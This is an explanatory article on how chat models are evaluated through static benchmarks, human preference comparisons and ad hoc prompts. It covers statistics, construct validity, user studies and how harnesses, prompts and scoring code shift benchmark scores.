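# Evaluating chat models with static benchmarks, human preference comparisons and ad hoc prompts

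## Chat models and three ways of testing them

A chat model is a large language model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Anyone who builds on a chat model, or chooses one to use, needs a way to find out which models are better, and at what. Evaluators test chat models in three ways. They run static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule. They collect human preference comparisons, in which a person reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They also try the models out with ad hoc prompts of their own, which is often called vibe-testing.

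### What instruction tuning does

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given the line "Explain this clause in my lease", it may well produce another similar request, since such lines often appear in lists. In *From Tokens To Agents*, Barolo (2026) ran one instruction through two versions of a small open model. The base version extended the instruction as if it were the start of a document, and the tuned version answered it.

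Instruction tuning produces that second behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers, still by next-token prediction. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. The team used these rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a contractor prefers one to the other. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained on the written examples.

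Labelers preferred the tuned 175-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. They even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Exam scores moved far less. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave GPT-4 the same multiple-choice exams before and after this kind of training, and its average scores were 73.7% and 74.0%. Scores on some individual exams changed more. SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%, while the quantitative part of the GRE rose from 57.5% to 67.5%. OpenAI concluded that the later training did not substantially alter what the base model could do. That no longer holds as a general rule. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both the share of problems a model solved at the first attempt and the share it solved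 within 32 attempts, so the training widened the range of problems the model could solve as well as making good answers more frequent. Tuning can therefore make two chat models differ in ability as well as in manner.

### Why a conversation is harder to score than a letter

The standard example of a static benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, largely from practice exams. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and a program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as its answer, so the model never writes a sentence. Random guessing would score 25% on average. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks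 and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%. They chose multiple choice because generated text is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric.

This convenience has a drawback, though people dispute how serious it is. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models and argue that the total score mostly reflects recall of facts. Their evidence for a split between recall and reasoning is real but weak, because ability on the science and mathematics subjects correlates at 0.965 with ability on the rest, and the features of question wording that they studied explain under 4% of the variation in difficulty across the whole test. Their finding about choosing models is easier to accept. Someone who picks the top 50 models by total score for work that needs reasoning misses about 22% of the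 top 50 on the science and mathematics questions alone.

Chat models often get open questions. For example, a tenant might paste in this clause (invented here) and ask what it means: "The Tenant may end this agreement by giving two months' written notice, such notice not to expire before the end of the sixth month." A good answer explains that the tenant can leave at the end of month six at the earliest, and must give written notice by the end of month four to leave on that date. Hundreds of differently worded answers could explain this well. Older programs for scoring generated text count the words it shares with a reference answer, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, judged them ineffective for open questions. In the tenant example, changing "sixth" to "fifth" would make a correct explanation wrong, but it would still match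 the reference almost word for word.

People can judge such answers, but they do not always agree. Ouyang's labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues' raters, mostly graduate students, agreed on first answers 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them.

Further turns make matters worse, because what the tenant writes next depends on what the model has just written, so two models soon face different conversations. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, got around this by cutting complete instructions into pieces and having another model play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. They scored the answers by the original task's rule. Across 15 models, average performance fell from 90% with the whole instruction up front to 65% with the pieces. The models' best runs got only a little worse, but the gap between good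 and bad runs on the same task grew.

Newer models still have this problem. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 414 tasks, each both as a single message and with the same content spread over several turns. Performance was 91.7% with a single message and 55.4% over several turns. The only exceptions were the GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 versions in the study, which stayed at 85% or above on programming tasks however the conversation ran.

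A test that stops at the first answer can also mismeasure the gap between two models. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5 led the older GPT-4o by 17.0 points on the first answer and by 8.8 points two turns later. All these studies score one answer at a time, so they don't measure whether the tenant came away from the whole exchange knowing what to do. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn research, lists measuring this as an open problem.

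### One prompt, three tests

The tenancy clause can be used with all three methods. For a static benchmark, the evaluator adds that the tenancy began on 1 October and asks for the earliest date on which the tenant can end it. The options are (A) 30 November, (B) 31 January, (C) 31 March and (D) 31 May, and the correct answer is C. Someone who overlooks the second half of the clause will choose A, and someone who thinks notice can only begin after month six will choose D. B is the last day for giving notice, which a hasty reader might confuse with the day of leaving. Every model gets the same wording, and the marking takes no judgement. But a model can pick C and still write an explanation that no tenant could follow, or omit that the notice must be in writing.

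In a preference comparison, two models receive the tenant's request as written. A voter sees both answers without the models' names and chooses one or calls a tie. Clarity and completeness now affect the result, but so does the voter's ignorance. If the more fluent answer wrongly gives 31 May, a voter who has never read a lease may well prefer it.

In an ad hoc test, the evaluator types in the request and reads the reply. They might then ask whether an email counts as written notice, or claim that the landlord said otherwise to see if the model changes its answer. This can expose in two minutes a weakness that nobody had thought to test in a benchmark. But the test covers only one clause, and the evaluator usually knows which model is answering.

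Two of these methods lead to different verdicts in an example from the paper by Zheng and colleagues. They put an MMLU question about the US central bank's bond purchases to LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, and to Vicuna-13B, a chat model they trained from it. Both answered that the money supply would increase. When asked next for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna wrote readable paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and jobs. Vicuna's reply is plainly more useful, but it wrongly says that bond purchases push interest rates up, when they usually push them down. GPT-4, the judge in this example, rated the reply accurate, and a hurried human voter could easily have done the same.

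| Method | What stays the same | Who judges | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | Questions, key and scoring rule, for every model | Usually a program | High to write, low to rerun | Clarity, usefulness, anything outside the question set |
| Human preference comparison | The prompt, within each pair of answers | A person who does not know which model wrote what | Slow and expensive; close contests need hundreds of votes | Errors that the voter cannot spot |
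| Ad hoc prompts | Nothing, unless the evaluator keeps a record | The evaluator | Minutes | Whatever the evaluator did not think to try |

### From exams to votes

When MMLU appeared in 2020, exams suited the available models. GPT-3 was a base model, few people conversed with it, and the interesting question was how much it had learned from its training text. Two years later, exams were already a poor fit. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers were sending and found that only about 18% were classification and question answering, the staples of public test sets, while about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming.

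In early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, research groups released a series of open chat models, many of them built on LLaMA. The exams were a poor measure of these models. Vicuna-13B scored only modestly higher than LLaMA-13B on MMLU, 52.1% against 47.0%, but it scored 6.39 out of 10 against 2.61 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn open questions written by Zheng and colleagues. A smaller Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters and tuned on only about 3,000 conversations, scored 37.3% on MMLU, almost ten points below LLaMA-13B, yet its MT-Bench score of 5.95 was more than double LLaMA-13B's. GPT-4 graded the MT-Bench answers and Vicuna's own makers designed the test, so the exact sizes of these differences may not be reliable. Their direction agrees with what Ouyang's labelers had shown a year earlier.

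The same research group opened a public voting site, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), in April 2023. In the launch post, *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) argued that it was hard to write a program to grade open answers, so people would have to compare them. The site received about 4,700 votes in its first week. Vicuna-13B ranked first among the nine models, and LLaMA-13B ranked eighth.

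People never stopped testing models privately, and they took these trials more seriously as they came to distrust the public benchmarks. NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* describes researchers falling back on a model's "vibe" as they came to suspect that developers had tuned models to the well-known tests or trained them on the questions.

### Samples and error bars

An evaluator who wants to know how a model handles tenancy questions in general can try only a sample of them. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score, which is why *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing software for comparing evaluation results, treats a score as a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity.

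The standard error measures how much a score typically varies between samples of the same size. For a share of correct answers *p* on *n* independent questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a model answers 80 of 100 tenancy questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, here from 72% to 88%, and gives the range of true scores compatible with the result. (Strictly, if many evaluators drew their own samples and computed such intervals, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true score.) Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

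Suppose a second model gets 84 of the same 100 questions right, four more than the first. The evidence that it is better is weakest if the two models missed many different questions. It is strongest if the second model got everything the first got right and four more. Even then, if two equally good models differed on only four questions, the same model would get all four right one time in eight.

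The same arithmetic works for votes, using the share of comparisons won instead of the share of correct answers. The 3 points either side of InstructGPT's 85% are a 95% confidence interval. This calculation can't be done for a single ad hoc prompt.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) credits Chatbot Arena with making confidence intervals popular but finds them mostly absent from question-and-answer tests. Reported intervals can also be too narrow. If an evaluator collects five answers to each of 100 questions, the 500 results are not independent, because a model that gets a question wrong once tends to get it wrong again. Standard errors that account for these repeats can be more than three times as large as those that treat every result as independent, according to *evalci*.

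Confidence intervals also account only for random variation in which questions were sampled. Paquin and Jain cite an earlier check that put the share of wrong labels in MMLU at 6.49%. Adding more questions of the same quality would narrow the interval but would not reduce that share.

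## Deciding what claim the test must support

"Model A is better than model B at tenancy questions" could mean that A finds the right date more often, that tenants prefer its explanations, or that tenants who use it make fewer mistakes when they end a lease. An evaluator who doesn't choose a meaning before seeing the results can pick whichever one they support, perhaps without noticing. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models on 20 independent measures, with a 95% confidence interval for each difference. Each interval has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding zero, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

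The remedy is to write the claim down before running any tests. The evaluator notes the exact model versions, the evaluation setup (the system prompt, tools, number of attempts and so on), the kind of task, any people involved, the measure, the smallest difference that would matter, and what result would count against the claim. Researchers who run trials with human participants often file such a plan publicly in advance, a practice called preregistration.

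### Four kinds of claim

The weakest useful claim is that a model can do something at least once. One success proves it if the evaluator can verify the answer and rule out a lucky guess, so a single ad hoc prompt may be enough. Failures are weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a model that succeeds on 14% of attempts still has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and a better prompt might have worked sooner. Preference votes are not enough to establish the claim, since voters can miss errors.

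The claim that a model succeeds at a given rate is much stronger than the claim that it can succeed at all. If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50, but someone who asks once will nearly always get a wrong answer. Static benchmarks suit claims about rates, but the measured rate applies only to similar questions under the same evaluation setup. A handful of ad hoc prompts can't establish a rate because they aren't a sample from a defined set of questions. A win rate from human preference comparisons can't either, because a model can win 70% of votes against a weak opponent even when most of both models' answers are wrong.

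To show that people prefer a model's answers, the evaluator has to ask people, because benchmark scores don't measure preference. Preferences, however, are weak evidence of accuracy when the voters can't check the answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models, with ChatGPT highest on accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and hardly distinguished between them. These panels are too small to show how far lay and expert judgement differ in general, but the same problem appeared on a larger scale when raters were impressed by models that only imitated ChatGPT's style.

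People may also dislike some of the behaviour that keeps a model accurate. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used system prompts to give one model four personas that differed in how readily they agreed with the user. The personas that best kept to accurate answers under pressure were not necessarily the ones users rated highest. However, the study measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so it does not show that users would choose a wrong answer over a right one in the same conversation.

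None of the three methods can establish the last kind of claim, that people do better work with a model. That takes an experiment in which the evaluator randomly assigns people to one model, another or none, and scores what they produce. Asking them how well they did is not enough. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small randomised pilot, students became more confident whether or not they had a model. Those who had one were no faster or more accurate, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios every team with a model chose a wrong answer.

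### From a score to a claim

Most claims go beyond what the test behind them measured. Legal reasoning, for example, is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where the same problem arises with personality. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of lease questions correctly and someone concludes that it will help tenants. That conclusion depends on the individual questions, the skill they sample, a wider ability behind that skill, and the model's usefulness in practice.

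The items may not accurately measure what the model knows. The answer key may be wrong, the model may have seen the question in training, or the scoring program may misread a correct answer. A model that knows the answer can also lose the mark for a misplaced bracket if the test requires structured output such as JSON. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed have this requirement.

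Even sound items may be a poor sample of the skill. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Lease questions from a single textbook could have the same weakness if every tenancy in the book starts on the first of the month.

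The next inference is from a particular skill to a wider ability. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They are less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. One check is whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two criteria as the core of construct validity. MMLU looks weak on discriminant validity, because Paquin and Jain found that ability on its science and mathematics questions closely tracks ability on the rest.

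A model can have the ability and still be of little use if, for example, the tenant doesn't mention when the tenancy began and the model doesn't ask. The product may also behave differently from the model the evaluator tested. Evaluators usually send benchmark questions through an API, a connection for programs, and the title of a September 2026 paper gives its finding: *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*.

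### What benchmark papers report

For their review, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search, a first screening by a language model and a manual check narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts read them and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

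Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, though the reviewers counted even modest evidence, such as the authors' suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better.

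These figures are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. It measures what authors reported, so a benchmark whose paper gives no definition or significance test might still be a good one, though users have less information to judge it by.

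The review ends with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks, which also serve as a checklist for anyone choosing one:

1. Define the phenomenon, and measure its parts separately if it has several.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If the test needs a strict output format, for instance, test the formatting skill on its own as well.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, and include reworded versions, because models are sensitive to phrasing.
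4. When reusing an older dataset, explain what has changed and compare scores on the two versions.
5. Check for contamination and keep some items private.
6. Justify the sample size and report the uncertainty of every main score.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether they come from the ability in question or from something else.
8. Explain why the tasks and the scoring rule support the claim, and where they fall short.

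Error analysis can also show which kind of claim a score supports. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the highest scores came from answers the model was unlikely to produce. The model could do those tasks, but a user should not have expected it to.

### When people use the model

To test how well benchmark scores indicate what people achieve with a model, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned MMLU questions into conversations in *ChatBench*. They used 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios, and two models, the strong GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Their main, preregistered study had 650 paid online participants. Each answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, without knowing its name, and earned ten cents per correct answer. Half were asked to try the chatbot questions alone first, while the other half could use the chatbot immediately.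 The researchers also gave each model every question 50 times without a user.

On their own, the models differed in accuracy by 25 percentage points. With users, the gap was 9 points for people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points for those who had tried the question first. The model that did better on the benchmark also did better with users, but the benchmark greatly overstated how much the choice mattered. It also predicted users' accuracy on individual questions poorly. The correlation between a model's accuracy alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, whereas Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if users had made no difference.

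Part of the mismatch came from the exam format. The models' scores differed from users' results by 21 points on average when the models had to reply with a single letter, and by 10 points when they could write freely. An evaluator can switch to free-form answers without recruiting anyone.

The rest had much to do with how people asked. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user roughly copies the question and submits the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up wrong although GPT-4o alone had answered the question correctly all 50 times. The model gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. Often the user had asked a related question and left out something essential. But users also caught mistakes, especially Llama's, which helps explain why the gap narrowed.

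The chatbots were still useful. Participants who first tried a question alone used them to correct 54% of their wrong answers, and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The study's main limits are that it told people what to ask about and covered only exam questions and two models from 2024. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) reports a similar result for assistants that look up documents before answering. With human users, a model with 8 billion parameters was as accurate as one with 70 billion. The more accurate models mostly got no better ratings than one with 3 billion, so user ratings would not have shown which model helped people most.

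Unlike ChatBench participants, who had the whole question in front of them, patients have to work out what to mention. Andrew Bean, the first author of the benchmark review, also led a randomised study of this problem at the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The team asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. The team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

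The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for any mention of a relevant condition:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

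Participants who used a model did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was no worse at choosing a course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation, although the confidence intervals overlap.

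So information was lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many users also failed to pick out the right suggestion when they got one, partly because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Wording mattered as well. Bean told The New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences" (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026). Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but the chatbot sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

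Tests without human participants did not reveal the problem. The team gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models typically reached the pass mark of 60%, and in several cases they scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Using language models to play the patients did not help much either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for a given scenario hardly predicted those of real people. However, with only ten scenarios, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

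Comparing the models alone with people using them is a little unfair to the users, since the models received a complete description written by doctors. The comparison with the control group avoids this problem and is the relevant one for judging whether people do better with a model. It is still limited because the participants were not ill, the conditions were common, and the conversations took place between August and October 2024. The Oxford team expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but could not say whether their users would also do better.

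### Results with newer models

Later research does not settle that question. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. But the test used scenarios written by clinicians and involved no patients, so it supports a claim only about the product's error rate on such scenarios. Real patients might get better or worse advice. There is also reason to expect communication to remain a weak point, because the 2026 models that Chen and colleagues tested still did much worse when a task was spread over several messages.

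Results with professionals are more encouraging. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions on skin conditions, and the researchers did not tell them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate with the model but also placed unwarranted trust in it. This does not contradict the Oxford result, because physicians are better equipped than the public to judge a medical answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinical work and found that people with a model did not always outperform the model alone. They rate the evidence as preliminary and highly dependent on context. A claim that people do better work with a model therefore has to be tested with the people and the task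 in question.

### Rewriting a vague claim

The claim "A is smarter than B" is too vague to test. Someone choosing a model for a tenants' advice service could replace it with three specific claims about A, and might well find that some are true and others false. For instance, A might calculate dates more reliably, while B is better at asking tenants for missing information. The details below are invented.

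1. On enquiries drawn at random from the service's records, with the same system prompt and one attempt each, A gives the correct end date more often than B, by at least 5 percentage points.
2. Tenants who read both models' answers to their own enquiry, without knowing which model wrote which, choose A's answer more often than B's.
3. When the service randomly assigns tenants to A or B, those with A are more likely to write a notice letter that a housing lawyer accepts as valid.

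## Running a static benchmark and reading its score

The first claim about the tenants' advice service, that A gives the correct end date more often than B, calls for a static benchmark. The claim specifies the system prompt and the number of attempts because a score depends on both the model and the evaluation setup. Changing the setup can move the score by far more than the 5 points in the claim.

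### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional puzzle games made by ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks and competitions. A model gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and goal of each game by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model uses with the number human players needed, so a score of 50% does not mean the model finished half the games.

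In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% on the setup ARC Prize uses to compare different companies' models. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

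OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness can affect a model's score. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

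The harness can also change which model comes first:

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC Prize's *Results* gives Fable's score as 97.7% but doesn't name the harness. This is presumably an adapter score, since Faisal gives 81.2% for the Standard harness. The other figures are also Faisal's. With the adapter, Gemini 4 Argon almost ties with Fable, but without the adapter it trails by 31 points.

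OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings it uses in its own products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Each is right about a different question. A company that will use a model through its provider's own interface should care more about the adapter score. The Standard score shows how models perform under one minimal interface, but that interface puts models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning at a greater disadvantage when the harness discards that reasoning.

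ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that from September the foundation's leaderboard will show both the Standard harness and adapter results, clearly labelled. Labels matter because the *Results* page has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, which lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on the Standard harness in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on the adapter in September. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but about 37 points of the apparent rise came from the change of harness.

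### The items and the prompt

An evaluator first has to choose the questions, and the mix affects the score. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions about end dates correctly and 70% of questions about deposits. It would score 82.5% on a set with equal numbers of each and 90% on a set where four in five are about dates. The total therefore means little unless the reader knows the mix, and the evaluator should match the mix to the enquiries the service gets.

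Whether the questions are public also matters. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but 7.8% on the leaderboard, which uses games that ARC Prize does not publish. The public games may simply be easier, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, reports top scores only for its semi-private and private tasks, to reduce the risk that developers have tuned their systems to the test or trained on it.

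Next, the evaluator has to format the question correctly for the model. A chat template is the fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. A provider's API applies the template automatically, but evaluators who run an open-weight model themselves can easily apply the wrong one or none. Formatting can have a large effect on scores, and not always in the expected direction. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math base models scored about 60% higher on average on mathematics benchmarks when given only the question than when given the customary four worked examples first. Chat models usually need their own template because their developers trained them with it.

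A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The persona study in the previous section changed only the system prompt, and this affected how well one model kept to accurate answers under pressure. Even neutral rewording has some effect. Across 24 styles of prompt tested in 2024, scores on the original MMLU varied by 4 to 5 points, and scores on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, varied by about 2. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that a polite request and a blunt order could produce very different results on a single question, but that the differences largely cancelled out over the whole set. Wording is therefore a bigger concern in a test of 20 questions than in a test of 2,000.

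### Letters, free answers and extraction

Multiple-choice options give information away. If a model works out that the tenant from the earlier example can leave on 30 April, it won't find that date among the options and may try again until it reaches 31 March. A tenant who asks the same model will get the wrong date. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models can often answer popular benchmark questions from the options alone. But requiring a single-letter answer can understate what a model can do, because it leaves no room to work through the problem. In ChatBench, letting the models write freely halved the mismatch between their scores and the results of people who used them.

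When models answer in free text, a program has to find the final answer in each reply and decide whether it matches the answer key. In early 2025, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and ran a popular leaderboard for them, found that its program was missing correct answers to hard mathematics problems when a model wrote them in an unexpected form. It replaced the program with a more flexible one and scored the same 3,751 models again. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that models gained 4.66 points on average and that some DeepSeek models almost tripled their scores.

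Even when the answers are letters, a score can depend on how the program determines which one the model chose. In 2023, Hugging Face compared three implementations of MMLU. One compared the probabilities of the four letters, another took the most probable token even if it wasn't one of those letters, and the third compared the probabilities of the complete answer texts. LLaMA-65B scored about 64% with the first two and 48.8% with the third.

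### Attempts, thinking and tools

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next token. Many evaluators set it to zero to get the same answer every time, but the answers often still vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes how the arithmetic rounds, which can change which token is most probable. Once one token differs, the rest of the reply can diverge.

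Setting the temperature to zero is also the wrong way to reduce noise if users will run the model at another temperature, because the evaluator then measures behaviour that users won't see. Miller recommends instead collecting several answers per question and averaging their scores. This matters most on small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran reasoning models repeatedly on small mathematics tests such as AIME, which has 30 problems a year, and found that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across runs that differed only in the random seed.

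Averaging a model's scores over repeated attempts doesn't change the expected score, but grading only its most common answer to each question can raise it. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1-Zero model solved 71.0% of the AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt and 86.7% when the most common of 64 answers was graded.

Many current models let the user choose how much thinking they do before answering, and this choice can interact with the rest of the setup. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels. On the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with no extra thinking, 17.5% at the low setting, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. Extra thinking on each move evidently matters much less when the model can keep its earlier reasoning.

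A model's lead can depend on the same setting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 led the combined index of the testing company Artificial Analysis at its maximum setting, but one level down it tied with its rivals at 62. Someone who can't afford the maximum setting should compare models at the price they will pay.

Access to tools also changes scores. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o4-mini solved 92.7% of the AIME 2025 problems alone and 99.5% with a Python interpreter, and warned against comparing the second score with those of models without tools. ARC Prize gives a similar warning about a third harness, in which GPT-6 Astra could run code. The model wrote a maze solver for one game and added programs to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools,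 because its human testers did not have even a scratch pad.

### The scoring code

In the last step, a program grades the answers, and it can be stricter than intended. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. The grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After Anthropic fixed these faults and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

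Rules for scoring incomplete runs are easy to overlook. On its leaderboard, ARC Prize counts a task as wrong if the model produced no complete output. That is reasonable when the model ran out of time, but a dropped connection would also lower the score.

An evaluator can catch most of these faults in an afternoon. They should test the scoring program on correct answers written in several styles, which should all get full marks, and on wrong answers, which should all get zero. They should then read about 30 of the model's replies that were marked wrong and check that they are wrong. They should also save the raw replies, so that they can correct the program later without running the model again.

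### When the answer key is wrong

Even a perfect scoring program gives wrong scores if the answer key is wrong. The 6.49% error rate mentioned earlier for MMLU comes from *Are We Done with MMLU?* by Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024). They examined 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and released the corrected set as MMLU-Redux. Their estimate includes questions with wrong keys, several right answers, no right answer or unclear wording. The errors were spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had a fault, so a virology score on the original test is close to worthless.

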